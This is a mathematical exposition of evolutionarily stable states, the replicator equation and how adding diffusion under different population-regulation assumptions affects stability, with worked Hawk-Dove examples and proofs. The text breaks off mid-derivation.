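# Evolutionarily stable states in spatially distributed populations

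## What do equilibrium and evolutionary stability mean in a well-mixed population?

Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematical biology that studies traits whose success depends on how common they are. For example, a stag that fights without restraint may do well among timid rivals but badly among others like itself. The theory uses the payoff tables of game theory but does not assume that players reason about their choices. Individuals instead inherit or copy their behaviour, and payoffs measure reproductive success.

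Most of the theory assumes a well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Real organisms meet mainly their neighbours, and they move about. Mathematicians have modelled this by letting the users of each strategy diffuse through a region, as heat diffuses along a bar. They have then asked whether the mixes of strategies that selection maintains in a well-mixed population persist in the region. Their answers build on the well-mixed theory and a little mathematics about diffusion.

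### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

Suppose individuals meet in pairs and each uses one of k strategies. The entry a_ij of the payoff matrix A is the payoff to strategy i when it meets strategy j. A mix p = (p_1, …, p_k) lists the share of the population using each strategy. In a well-mixed population, a user of strategy i meets a user of strategy j with probability p_j, so its expected payoff is (Ap)_i = Σ_j a_ij p_j. A small group with mix q in a population with mix p has mean payoff q·Ap = Σ_i q_i (Ap)_i, and the population's own mean payoff is p·Ap.

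Here is a two-strategy case with convenient numbers.

| | against strategy 1 | against strategy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to strategy 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| payoff to strategy 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The best response to each strategy is the other one, so whichever strategy is rare has the advantage. If a share p_1 of the population uses strategy 1, the payoffs are 1.1 − 0.3p_1 for strategy 1 and 0.9 + 0.3p_1 for strategy 2. Both equal 1 when p_1 = 1/3.

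That mix, (1/3, 2/3), is a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, define a Nash equilibrium of such a symmetric game as a mix p̂ that is a best reply to itself:

p·Ap̂ ≤ p̂·Ap̂ for every mix p.

At (1/3, 2/3) every mix earns 1, so the condition holds with equality. Neither pure population satisfies it. For example, when everyone uses strategy 1, each individual earns 0.8, but a newcomer using strategy 2 would earn 1.2.

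Nash equilibrium is too weak a condition for biology because it allows a mutant to do as well as the rest of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two S1 users each get a payoff of 2 when they meet, and users in every other pairing get 1. A population of S2 users is at a Nash equilibrium because a lone S1 mutant gets 1, like everyone else. But selection doesn't remove the mutant. Once a second one appears and the two meet, they get more than the rest, and S1 can take over.

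### Evolutionarily stable strategies and states

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why males of the same species so often hold back when they fight. Snakes, for instance, wrestle each other without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for a benefit to the individual, and for a behaviour that selection would keep in place once most of the population had it. They called such a behaviour an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS.

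A simulation ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged a payoff of −19.5 against other Hawks, while "Mouse", which runs at the first sign of danger, averaged +19.5 against Hawks. Mice can therefore invade a population of Hawks. "Retaliator", which fights by the rules until the opponent breaks them, was stable in the simulation because no other style did better in a population of Retaliators, though Mouse did equally well.

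Under the same article's more careful definition, strategy I is an ESS if it earns more against I than any alternative J does or, where the two tie, if it earns more against J than J earns against itself. Read strictly, this definition rules out Retaliator. Retaliators and Mice never start a dangerous fight with each other, so all four payoffs between them are 29.0, and the second condition requires more than a tie. In the notation of mixes, p̂ is an ESS if it is a Nash equilibrium and p·Ap < p̂·Ap for every other p with p·Ap̂ = p̂·Ap̂.

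An interior state is a mix in which every strategy is present. At an interior equilibrium, all strategies have the same payoff, so every alternative ties and the second condition alone determines whether the state is evolutionarily stable. Requiring a strict Nash equilibrium, which allows no ties, would be too strong because it would exclude every mixed population.

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, folded the two conditions into one. Let a small fraction ε of a population at p̂ switch to q, so that the new mix is p = (1 − ε)p̂ + εq. Stability against q means that the residents out-earn the deviants in this new population: p̂·Ap > q·Ap. Multiply both sides by ε, add (1 − ε) p̂·Ap to each, and the result is

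p̂·Ap > p·Ap for every p ≠ p̂ close to p̂.

The ESS inequality requires a stable mix to earn more against every nearby mix than the nearby mix earns against itself. In the two-strategy example, the difference between these payoffs is 0.6(p_1 − 1/3)², which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so (1/3, 2/3) is an ESS.

An expression like (1/3, 2/3) can describe either an individual's strategy or the state of a population. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, noted that a population at this mixed ESS may consist of identical animals that each choose at random, using strategy 1 a third of the time, or of a third that always use strategy 1 and two thirds that always use strategy 2. The ESS is a strategy in the first case and aEpopulation state in the second, and Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game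 Dynamics*, wrote of an evolutionarily stable *state*. The inequality is the same for both. Models with diffusion normally take the second reading, in which each individual has one fixed strategy and keeps it when it moves, so the mix of strategies can differ from place to place.

### The replicator equation

The ESS inequality compares payoffs and contains no rule for how a population changes. Taylor and Jonker supplied a rule by assuming that offspring use their parent's strategy and that payoff *is* growth rate. If n_i individuals use strategy i, then

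dn_i/dt = n_i (Ap)_i.

Adding these up over all strategies shows that the total N grows at the mean rate, dN/dt = N (p·Ap). Differentiating the share p_i = n_i/N by the quotient rule then gives

dp_i/dt = p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap].

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population's mean payoff. Shares change smoothly, so the equation assumes a population large enough that single births and deaths barely affect them. A strategy with zero share stays at zero, so selection alone never introduces new strategies.

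For the example the equation reduces to

dp_1/dt = p_1 (1 − p_1)(0.2 − 0.6p_1).

The right-hand side is positive below p_1 = 1/3 and negative above it, so the population moves to (1/3, 2/3) from any starting mix that contains both strategies. Near the equilibrium, deviations shrink at the rate 0.6 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/15 ≈ 0.133, so they halve roughly every 5.2 units of time.

### What the replicator equation leaves out

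Adding the same amount c to every payoff doesn't change the difference between (Ap)_i and the mean p·Ap, because both rise by c. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that the amount may depend on the current mix. For example, adding a constant c_j to column j of the matrix gives a bonus to anyone who meets a user of strategy j. In a well-mixed population everybody meets such users equally often, so all payoffs rise by c_j p_j. The bonus also cancels from both sides of the Nash condition and of the ESS inequality.

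This freedom makes it easy to recognise a familiar game when its payoffs have been shifted. The textbook Hawk-Dove model of animal fights has a prize worth G and an injury that reduces the payoff by C, with C greater than G. Two Hawks average (G − C)/2 each, two Doves average G/2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets G and the Dove gets 0. With G = 0.4 and C = 1.2, adding 1.2 to the first column and 0.7 to the second gives exactly the matrix in the table above, with Hawk as strategy 1. The familiar rule that the stable share of Hawks is G/C again gives 1/3.

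Such a shift does change the *numbers* of individuals. With the payoffs in the table, a population at the ESS grows at rate 1, multiplying by about 2.7 in every unit of time. If 1 is subtracted from all four payoffs, a population at the ESS stays constant in size, but the shares still follow the same course from any starting point. Novozhilov, Posvyanskii and Bratus (2011), in *On the reaction-diffusion replicator systems*, show more generally that adding any function F(N) of the total population to every payoff, such as one that falls as numbers rise, leaves the replicator equation for the shares unchanged. Models with unlimited growth and models in which crowding limits growth can therefore have the same replicator equation.

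### Equilibrium and stability

A rest point is a mix at which the shares do not change. It is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if such a population also returns to it. The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory is a set of results, with short proofs, that link these notions to the game-theoretic ones.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. By definition, no strategy can earn more than the mean payoff at a Nash equilibrium p̂. Because the mean is an average over the strategies in use, each of those must earn exactly the mean, so their shares don't change. But not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Any pure population is a rest point because no other strategy is present to grow, yet the all-Hawk population above is not a Nash equilibrium.

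Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some absent strategy would earn more than the mean there and, by continuity, in every mix sufficiently close by. However small that strategy's initial share, it grows exponentially until the population has left the neighbourhood. The converse is again false. In a game that pays 1 for matching the opponent and −1 for not matching, the half-and-half mix is a Nash equilibrium, but even the slightest majority for either strategy grows until everyone plays that strategy.

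The link that matters most for spatial models is that every ESS is asymptotically stable. Taylor and Jonker proved this under a mild extra condition, and Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund then removed the condition with an argument of a few lines. Take the function

V(p) = Σ p̂_i ln p_i,

where the sum runs over the strategies present in p̂. (They worked with the product of the terms p_i^p̂_i, whose logarithm is V.) Two facts about it are enough.

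- V has its only maximum at p̂. Because the logarithm is concave, V(p) − V(p̂) = Σ p̂_i ln(p_i/p̂_i) ≤ ln Σ p_i ≤ 0, and equality throughout requires p = p̂.
- Near p̂, V increases with time. The replicator equation gives dV/dt = Σ p̂_i (dp_i/dt)/p_i = Σ p̂_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] = p̂·Ap − p·Ap, which the ESS inequality makes positive for every p other than p̂.

Near p̂, V rises along every solution and has its only maximum at p̂, so a population that starts nearby converges to p̂. It cannot move away, because V would have to fall, and it cannot settle at another nearby mix, because V is still rising there. If p̂ is interior, the ESS inequality holds for all mixes, and the population converges to p̂ from any start at which every strategy is present. A function that changes in only one direction along solutions, as V does, is called a Lyapunov function. The difference V(p̂) − V(p) is the Kullback–Leibler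 divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, and lecture notes from Charles University base the proof on this form.

An asymptotically stable mix need not be an ESS; Taylor and Jonker constructed a three-strategy game in which one is not. A two-strategy game always has an ESS unless both strategies earn the same in every population, but a three-strategy game may have none. In rock-scissors-paper, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equal mix is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not an ESS because p̂·Ap − p·Ap is zero for every p. V therefore stays constant, and the population circles the equilibrium forever without converging to it or spiralling away.

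### Diffusion and spatial modes

Now let individuals have positions. Picture a row of sites a small distance h apart, with u(x) individuals at site x, each of whom hops to the left-hand or the right-hand neighbour at the same rate r. Arrivals at x come at the rate r u(x − h) + r u(x + h) and departures at the rate 2r u(x), so the number at x changes in proportion to the gap between the neighbours' average and its own value. As the sites move closer together, with d = rh² held fixed, the rule becomes the diffusion equation

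∂u/∂t = d ∂²u/∂x².

The second derivative measures how sharply the profile bends. At a peak it is negative, and the number of individuals falls. LibreTexts' *PDEs separation of variables and the heat equation* describes the same effect for heat, which flows away from the maximum. In a trough the number rises. On a straight slope it stays the same, because as many individuals arrive from the more crowded side as leave for the less crowded one. In two or three dimensions, the Laplace operator, written Δ, replaces the second derivative. It adds up the second derivatives in each direction and also measures how a point differs from its surroundings.

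Net movement past a point is proportional to the slope of the profile there, so if nobody crosses the edge of the region, the slope at the edge must be zero. This condition is called a no-flux boundary, and it is like an insulated end on a heated bar. With no-flux boundaries, diffusion redistributes the population without changing its total size.

Suppose a population on an interval of length 1 starts slightly too dense on the left, with density u = 1 + 0.1 cos(πx), which falls from 1.1 at the left end to 0.9 at the right. The cosine has slope zero at both ends, as the boundary conditions require. Its second derivative is the same cosine multiplied by −π², so diffusion keeps the shape of the disturbance and only reduces its height, in proportion to e^(−dπ²t). With d = 0.01, the decay rate is about 0.099 and the height halves every 7 units of time.

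The waves cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on behave in the same way, except that cos(kπx) decays at the rate dk²π². These waves are the spatial modes of the interval, and with λ_k = k²π², the k-th mode decays at the rate dλ_k. Any reasonable starting profile is the sum of a constant and such cosines, called its Fourier cosine series, so its change over time is the sum of the changes in its parts. *Fourier Cosine Series* (Peirce, 2017) uses this method to solve the heat equation with these boundaries. Fine ripples decay much faster than broad ones. At d = 0.01, the tenth mode halves in 0.07 units of time, while the first mode, a broad tilt from one end to the other, takes a hundred times as long and is always the last to disappear.

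Regions of other shapes have their own modes, which are the solutions ψ of Δψ + λψ = 0 with zero slope across the edge, and their own smallest non-zero λ, written λ_1. On an interval of length L, λ_1 = π²/L², so doubling the length makes the slowest mode four times slower.

In the two-strategy example, selection alone corrects a small error in the mix at the rate 2/15, while diffusion alone flattens the broadest disturbance on the unit interval at the rate π²d. The two rates are equal when d is about 0.0135. If d is smaller, individuals move more slowly, and selection removes a local excess of strategy 1 before movement evens it out.

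## Why can diffusion not simply be added to the replicator equation?

Modellers usually put a population into space by taking the equation for its growth and adding a diffusion term. For the replicator equation, this would give

∂p_i/∂t = p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d_i Δp_i,

where p_i(x, t) is now the share of strategy i among the individuals at place x, and d_i is the rate at which its users diffuse. Novozhilov and colleagues point out that this generally fails, because the shares have to sum to 1 at every place.

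Adding up the equations for all the strategies shows why. The selection terms cancel, as they do in a well-mixed population, leaving the sum of the diffusion terms, Σ d_i Δp_i. If every rate equals d, this sum is d times the Laplacian of Σ p_i. That Laplacian is zero because Σ p_i is 1 everywhere, so the shares continue to sum to 1.

If the strategies diffuse at different rates, the values of p_i stop summing to one and are no longer shares. With two strategies, p_2 = 1 − p_1, so Δp_2 = −Δp_1 and the sum changes at the rate (d_1 − d_2) Δp_1. For example, if p_1 = 1/3 + 0.1 cos(πx) on the unit interval, with d_1 = 0.03 and d_2 = 0.02, the sum starts to fall by about 0.01 per unit of time at the left end and to rise at the same rate at the right end.

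Unequal dispersal rates are hard to rule out on biological grounds. Hutson and Vickers (1992), in *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's*, argue that how fast an individual disperses may well depend on its strategy, or even be part of it. For instance, an animal that runs from every fight will probably travel further than one that stays to fight.

### From numbers to shares

The trouble arises because individuals diffuse and shares do not. Let n_i(x, t) be the number of users of strategy i at place x, or more exactly their density, and let N = Σ n_i be the local total. If payoff is growth rate, then

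∂n_i/∂t = n_i (Ap)_i + d_i Δn_i, with p_i = n_i/N.

The numbers of individuals playing each strategy need not sum to a fixed total, so the strategies can diffuse at different rates. *Finite and Infinite Population Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors in One Dimension* (Griffin, Mummah and deForest, 2020) derives the equal-rate version from a row of cells whose occupants play against random members of neighbouring cells, reproduce and sometimes move to one of those cells. As the cells and time steps shrink together, reproduction and movement become separate terms, provided the two processes run at comparable speeds. Durrett and Levin assumed much faster movement in a Hawk-Dove model and arrived at different equations.

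The shares follow from the numbers by the quotient rule:

∂p_i/∂t = (1/N) (∂n_i/∂t − p_i ∂N/∂t).

Reproduction contributes the usual replicator term. If all the rates equal d, movement contributes (d/N)(Δn_i − p_i ΔN). Now write n_i as N p_i and apply the product rule twice:

Δ(N p_i) = N Δp_i + 2 ∇N·∇p_i + p_i ΔN.

Here ∇ is the gradient, which in one dimension is just the slope ∂/∂x. The last term cancels, which leaves

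∂p_i/∂t = p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d Δp_i + (2d/N) ∇N·∇p_i.

Even when all strategies diffuse at the same rate, adding diffusion to the replicator equation leaves out a term. This term is zero where the population density N or the mix of strategies is locally uniform. Elsewhere, it shifts the mix in sparse areas toward that of denser areas nearby.

Suppose that, of two neighbouring sites, one has 900 individuals who all use strategy 1, the other has 100 who all use strategy 2, and a tenth of each group moves to the other site. The crowded site now has 810 users of strategy 1 and 10 of strategy 2, so the share of strategy 1 there falls only from 100% to 98.8%. The sparse site has 90 of each, so the share of strategy 1 there rises from zero to 50%. If both sites had started with 500 individuals, the shares would have been 90% and 10%. The migration rate is the same in both cases, but when the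 populations are unequal, more migrants leave the crowded site, and each migrant changes the shares more at the sparse site because fewer individuals live there.

In the continuous equation, the extra term shifts the profile of shares toward lower density at a speed of 2d times the density gradient divided by the density. With d = 0.01 and a density that halves every tenth of the region's length, the speed is about 0.14 region lengths per unit of time.

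The same term appears in population genetics, in models of spreading genes. Broadbridge, Bradshaw and colleagues (2002), in *Huxley and Fisher equations for gene propagation*, trace it to the net migration of the total population and credit J. G. Skellam with analysing its effect in 1973. They also note that in the special case where density changes exponentially with distance, the shift has the same speed everywhere, so the term vanishes for an observer moving with it. *After the games are over*, a study of species extending their range, includes a case in which growth does not slow with crowding and the density gradient never disappears, which maintains a net flow of genotypes from dense areas to sparse ones.

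Griffin and colleagues remove the extra term by letting N go to infinity uniformly over the region, so they call the equation without it the infinite-population model. But the term depends only on the ratio ∇N/N, and multiplying the density by a thousand everywhere leaves that ratio unchanged. The limit therefore requires the density to be even in relative terms, and a very large population with a steep density gradient still has the extra term.

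Selection itself produces such gradients. Adding up the equations for the numbers gives

∂N/∂t = N (p·Ap) + d ΔN,

so places where the mean payoff is higher fill up faster, even if the density was level to begin with. This spoils a convenience of the well-mixed theory. There, the Hawk-Dove game with G = 0.4 and C = 1.2 has the same replicator equation as the shifted matrix with entries 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.9. In the Hawk-Dove game, an all-Dove place grows at the rate 0.2 and a place at the ESS at only 0.133, so the Doves' place becomes the more crowded and its mix spreads into the other. With the shifted matrix the rates are 0.9 and 1, and the flow goes the other way. The two games are no longer equivalent once their players can move.

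The shares alone therefore do not determine how they change over time. Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026), in *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, give this as one reason why spatially varying replicator equations are still uncommon. Early spatial models tracked both numbers and shares, and some later ones couple the shares to a separate equation for total density. The alternative is to assume something about how the population is regulated, and most of the theory comes from four such assumptions.

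### Equal rates and an even density

The oldest approach is to work with shares and assume whatever makes that legitimate. Fisher (1937), in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes*, modelled a favourable mutation spreading along a line such as a shore. If p is the frequency of the mutant gene and m its advantage, the equation is

∂p/∂t = m p(1 − p) + d ∂²p/∂x².

This is a two-strategy replicator equation with diffusion, in which one strategy always earns m more than the other. As Broadbridge and colleagues stress, Fisher took the habitat to be occupied "with uniform density", and that removes the extra term. K. P. Hadeler (1981) studied the general version for k strategies:

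∂p_i/∂t = p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d Δp_i.

The equation assumes that all strategies diffuse at the same rate and that population density is and remains uniform across space, so selection may change the mix of strategies at a place but not the number of individuals there. These assumptions would hold in a fully occupied habitat where behaviour does not affect movement. Freire and colleagues mention another setting, the spread of several similar strains of an infection, where a suitable approximation gives equations in which strain frequencies diffuse directly.

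Assuming equal rates makes the model simpler. With k strategies, only k − 1 shares are independent, so a two-strategy game needs a single equation. But in *A note on the replicator equation with explicit space and global regulation*, Bratus', Posvyanskii and Novozhilov (2010) consider this assumption too strict in general, and the three remaining models do not make it.

### Local regulation

G. T. Vickers (1989) went back to numbers but kept the replicator equation's growth term:

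∂n_i/∂t = n_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d_i Δn_i.

Everyone at a place has their growth rate reduced by the mean payoff at that place. Births and deaths there then balance exactly, and the local total changes only through movement:

∂N/∂t = Σ d_i Δn_i.

If the density is uniform in space at some moment, this equals N(d_1 − d_2) Δp_1 for two strategies. The same quantity stopped the shares from summing to 1, but here it describes a real change in population density. The density falls where fast movers leave more quickly than slow movers arrive.

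When the rates are equal, the total density obeys the plain diffusion equation. Any unevenness in density then fades, and the extra term fades with it, leaving the equal-rate equation for the shares. Under local regulation, one can also still add a constant to any column of the matrix. Hutson and Vickers use this to reduce any two-strategy game to a matrix with two non-zero entries.

Ferrière and Michod (1999), in *Wave Patterns in Spatial Games and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describe the subtracted term as "chosen only for mathematical convenience". They know of no physiological or behavioural mechanism that would let individuals adjust their births and deaths to keep local average growth at exactly zero at all times. Bratus' and colleagues repeat the objection, and Novozhilov and colleagues doubt that local regulation is common in nature.

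In the equation, the number of individuals in any part of the region can change only when some of them cross that part's boundary. For this reason, Hutson and Vickers had already interpreted the equation as describing a habitat at carrying capacity, where the mix of strategies may still change. An example would be a cliff with a fixed number of nesting sites, where each death makes room for exactly one newcomer.

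This defence works well when everybody moves at the same rate, but it is much weaker when rates differ, which is the case the model is meant for. The reduction in growth depends on the local mix of strategies and not on the local number of individuals. Ten individuals and a thousand with the same mix therefore undergo the same reduction, and nothing brings an overcrowded place back to its capacity. In a stationary state with no-flux boundaries, the equation for N requires Σ d_i n_i to be the same everywhere, a relation that Hutson and Vickers also find for a front that stands still. With d_1 = 0.03 and d_2 = 0.02, a place occupied almost entirely by strategy 2 would hold one and a half times as many individuals as one occupied almost entirely by strategy 1, so both can hardly be at the carrying capacity of a uniform habitat.

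A habitat that really stayed full would have to offset arrivals and departures as well as births. Holding N constant in this stricter sense gives another equation:

∂p_i/∂t = p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d_i Δp_i − p_i Σ_j d_j Δp_j.

The last term keeps the sum of the shares equal to 1. For two strategies, the movement terms make p_1 diffuse at the rate d_1 p_2 + d_2 p_1, which varies with the local mix of strategies. Vickers's equation agrees with this one only if the diffusion rates are equal and the population density is uniform across space.

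### Density-dependent regulation

Cressman and Dash (1987), and later Cressman and Vickers (1997), in *Spatial and Density Effects in Evolutionary Game Theory*, made growth depend on crowding itself:

∂n_i/∂t = n_i [(Ap)_i + F(N)] + d_i Δn_i.

The function F falls as the local total N rises. Ferrière and Michod call it a background fitness, common to all strategies, and each individual adds its payoff from contests to it. F could represent food shortages or disease that spreads faster in a crowd, and it doesn't require individuals to know anything about the mean payoff around them.

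No quantity is exactly constant in this model. Each place tends towards the density at which growth stops, which depends on its mix of strategies. If the matrix has entries 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.9, and F(N) = −0.01N, then without movement a place at the ESS settles at 100 individuals, a place with only strategy 2 at 90, and a place with only strategy 1 at 80. If movement pushes a place at the ESS up to 120, its population starts to decline at the rate 0.2 and returns towards capacity, which does not happen under local regulation.

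The drawback is that population density and the mix of strategies can no longer be treated separately. Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix now changes how many individuals each place supports, and so changes the density gradients that affect how movement alters the strategies' shares. Ferrière and Michod describe the mathematics as very demanding, and chose local regulation for their analysis of when cooperators can displace defectors. They defend this choice partly because its results agree with those of a more detailed model by Hutson and Vickers, in which death rates depend on density. In both models, cooperators win at intermediate mobility and lose when they move very little or very much.

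That agreement holds for one game, but it doesn't generalise. Cressman and Vickers compared two spatial models that are both standard when there is no spatial variation, and found that they behaved quite differently. Whether patterns formed, and whether moving faster helped a strategy, depended crucially on which equations they used.

### Global regulation

Bratus' and colleagues also start from numbers, but divide by the total over the *whole region* instead of the local total. Let the region have volume 1 and let u_i(x, t) be n_i(x, t) divided by that total. Then

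∂u_i/∂t = u_i [(Au)_i − f(t)] + d_i Δu_i, with f(t) = ∫ u·Au dx.

Each density is divided by the regional total, which is the same at every place. The divisor therefore has no gradient, and no extra term appears, whatever the diffusion rates. With no-flux boundaries, movement doesn't change the regional total, so subtracting the regional mean growth rate f(t) keeps Σ ∫ u_i dx equal to 1. The sum of the u_i at a single place is the total density there relative to the regional average, and can be above or below 1.

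Earlier models of prebiotic evolution, in which self-copying molecules compete, also held the total constant. The condition suits molecules because an experimenter could enforce it in a well-stirred solution by drawing off the contents at an adjustable rate, and in principle could do so in an unstirred one by removing molecules equally from all parts. It is a stronger assumption for animals in a landscape, because it implies that a burst of births at one end immediately lowers growth at the other. The objection to local regulation applies here in another form, since something has to match losses everywhere to the average growth of the whole population.

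The payoff term also has a different meaning. (Au)_i is computed from densities rather than local shares, so it equals the ordinary payoff (Ap)_i multiplied by the local relative density. Where the population is twice as dense as average, all payoffs double, as if individuals had twice as many encounters. Novozhilov and colleagues note that replacing the local total with the regional one in a model with density-dependent regulation formally gives this equation, and they expect the two to behave similarly. But crowding lowers everyone's growth in the density-dependent model, whereas under global regulation it raises growth wherever payoffs are positive. Even adding the same constant to every entry of the matrix now matters, because the constant changes payoffs more in crowded places.

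All four models reduce to the same replicator equation for the shares when the population is uniform in space.

| Model | Equation | Diffusion rates | What stays constant | Biological reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rates in frequencies | ∂p_i/∂t = p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d Δp_i | equal | density at every place | an evenly filled habitat where strategy does not affect movement |
| Local regulation | ∂n_i/∂t = n_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap] + d_i Δn_i | may differ | local numbers, apart from movement | births and deaths balance at each place |
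| Density-dependent regulation | ∂n_i/∂t = n_i [(Ap)_i + F(N)] + d_i Δn_i | may differ | nothing exactly; density tends to a level set by the local mix | crowding lowers growth for all strategies alike |
| Global regulation | ∂u_i/∂t = u_i [(Au)_i − f(t)] + d_i Δu_i | may differ | total over the region | equal per-head losses everywhere; payoffs rise with local density |

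## When does an evolutionarily stable state stay stable at every diffusion rate?

A population with the same density and the same mix p̂ at every place is a stationary state of both the equal-rate equation and Vickers's equation for local regulation. Selection leaves the mix p̂ unchanged, and diffusion has no effect when the population is uniform. If p̂ is an ESS, the population in both models also returns to this state after a disturbance that varies from place to place, however fast or slowly the strategies diffuse.

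### Equal diffusion rates

In a well-mixed population, the function V(p) = Σ p̂_i ln p_i rises until the population reaches p̂. In a region the mix varies, so the natural replacement is the total of V over all places:

W = ∫ Σ p̂_i ln p_i dx.

Under the equal-rate equation, W changes through selection and through movement:

dW/dt = ∫ (p̂·Ap − p·Ap) dx + d ∫ Σ p̂_i Δp_i/p_i dx.

The first integral adds up the ESS inequality over the region. For an interior ESS the inequality holds for all mixes, so this integral is positive unless the mix is p̂ at every place. Integration by parts turns the second integral into

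∫ Σ p̂_i |∇p_i|²/p_i² dx,

because a no-flux boundary contributes nothing. This is positive unless every share is the same everywhere. W therefore rises until the population is uniform at p̂, where it has its maximum.

The starting arrangement hardly matters. Even if all users of a strategy start in one corner, under the diffusion equation there are immediately a few of them everywhere, so the logarithms are finite from then on.

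Movement raises W because the logarithm is concave. Suppose a strategy has a share of 10% at one site and 50% at an equally populated neighbouring site. The average of the logarithms of the two shares is −1.50. If the sites mix completely, both shares become 30%, and the average rises to −1.20.

The result is also true when density is uneven, provided local regulation holds and the diffusion rates are equal. The argument then uses ∫ N V(p) dx, which weights each place by its density N, in place of W. The extra term that uneven density adds to the equation for the shares cancels against the change in the weights, leaving the same two positive integrals, each weighted by N.

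With two strategies, a more elementary proof bounds the profile p_1(x) between two uniform populations. Freire and colleagues do this with a comparison principle, by which a solution that starts below another at every place stays below it. Diffusion does not change a uniform population, so such a population follows the ordinary replicator equation.

In the two-strategy example with its ESS at (1/3, 2/3), we can assume that the share of strategy 1 initially varies between 5% and 90% across the region. A uniform population starting at 5% rises toward 1/3, one starting at 90% falls toward 1/3, and the actual share at every place stays between the two. Solving the replicator equation for both uniform populations shows that every place is within one percentage point of 1/3 after about 34 units of time. This bound is the same for every diffusion rate and region size.

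With three or more strategies, mixes cannot be simply ordered from low to high, but Hadeler (1982), in *Nonlinear differential equations from biology*, cites a theorem of H. F. Weinberger that can be used instead. The theorem concerns a convex set of states that the dynamics without movement cannot leave. If all strategies diffuse at the same rate and every place starts inside the set, every place stays inside it, because diffusion only averages neighbouring states and an average of points in a convex set also lies in the set. The mixes for which V exceeds a given value form such a set, so the lowest value of V anywhere in the region never falls. When the rates differ, diffusion averages each strategy differently, and Hadeler notes that in general the theorem then holds only for sets that put separate upper and lower limits on each variable.

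### Hadeler's theorem

Novozhilov and colleagues attribute to Hadeler's 1981 paper the stronger result that any asymptotically stable interior mix of the replicator equation is globally stable in the equal-rate equation, whether or not it is an ESS. That cannot be true in general, because a population that starts uniform stays uniform and behaves exactly as if it were well mixed. An interior mix can therefore be globally stable in space only if it is already globally stable without space.

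A game due to the mathematician E. C. Zeeman (1980) is a counterexample:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| payoff to 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| payoff to 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

At the equal mix (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), each strategy earns 2/3. Linearising the replicator equation there gives the growth rates (−1 ± i√2)/3, so small disturbances spiral inwards and shrink at the rate 1/3, which makes the equal mix asymptotically stable. A population in which everyone uses strategy 1 is also stable, because its members earn 0 while a newcomer using another strategy would earn −3 or −1. Populations that start close to this second state never reach the equal mix, with or without diffusion.

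The original theorem probably assumes a symmetric payoff matrix, a_ij = a_ji. Hadeler's 1981 paper is titled *Diffusion in Fisher's population model*, and in the 1982 lecture Hadeler uses "Fisher's model" to mean the replicator equation of population genetics. The "strategies" in that equation are variants of a gene, and a_ij is the fitness of an animal that carries variants i and j. This fitness doesn't depend on which parent supplied which variant, so the matrix is symmetric.

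Symmetry is enough to make the theorem true. Write q = p − p̂ for a deviation from an interior equilibrium, so that the entries of q sum to zero. All strategies earn the same at p̂, which means that q·Ap̂ = 0. The ESS inequality then reduces to

q·Aq < 0 for every non-zero q whose entries sum to zero.

If A is symmetric, p̂·Aq is also zero, and the population's mean payoff is p·Ap = p̂·Ap̂ + q·Aq. Hadeler recalls that selection with a symmetric matrix never lowers mean fitness. An interior mix can therefore be asymptotically stable only if mean fitness has a strict maximum there, which means q·Aq < 0. Every stable interior mix of Fisher's model is thus an ESS, so the argument with W applies to it.

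Without symmetry, a weaker result holds. If small disturbances of the mix die away exponentially in a well-mixed population, they also die away in the equal-rate equation at any d, because the only effect of equal-rate diffusion on small disturbances is to subtract λ_k d from every growth rate in the k-th spatial mode. In Zeeman's game, for example, the decay rate rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + λ_k d.

### Different rates under local regulation

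This simple subtraction no longer works once strategies diffuse at different rates. *Evolutionary Games in Space* (Kronik and Cohen, 2009) states that adding diffusion may change which states are stable, with equal rates as an exception. Vickers nevertheless proved in 1989 that an ESS is stable under local regulation whatever the diffusion rates. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this result gratifying, since Nash equilibria that are stable without movement may become unstable with it.

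For an interior ESS and small disturbances, the proof takes only a few lines. Choose units so that the undisturbed density is 1, and disturb the numbers in a single spatial mode ψ_k:

n_i = p̂_i + c_i(t) ψ_k(x).

Under the linear approximation the modes do not affect each other, so one can study them separately. The disturbance in the *shares* is

q = c − (Σ c_i) p̂.

The subtraction removes any surplus of individuals that has the same mix as p̂, because such a surplus changes the density and not the mix. The entries of q sum to zero. The equation for local regulation then becomes

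dc_i/dt = p̂_i [(Aq)_i − p̂·Aq] − λ_k d_i c_i.

Now measure the size of the disturbance by ½ Σ c_i²/p̂_i. To find its rate of change, multiply the equation by c_i/p̂_i and add over all strategies. The selection terms add up to c·Aq − (Σ c_i) p̂·Aq, which is q·Aq, so

d/dt ½ Σ c_i²/p̂_i = q·Aq − λ_k Σ d_i c_i²/p̂_i.

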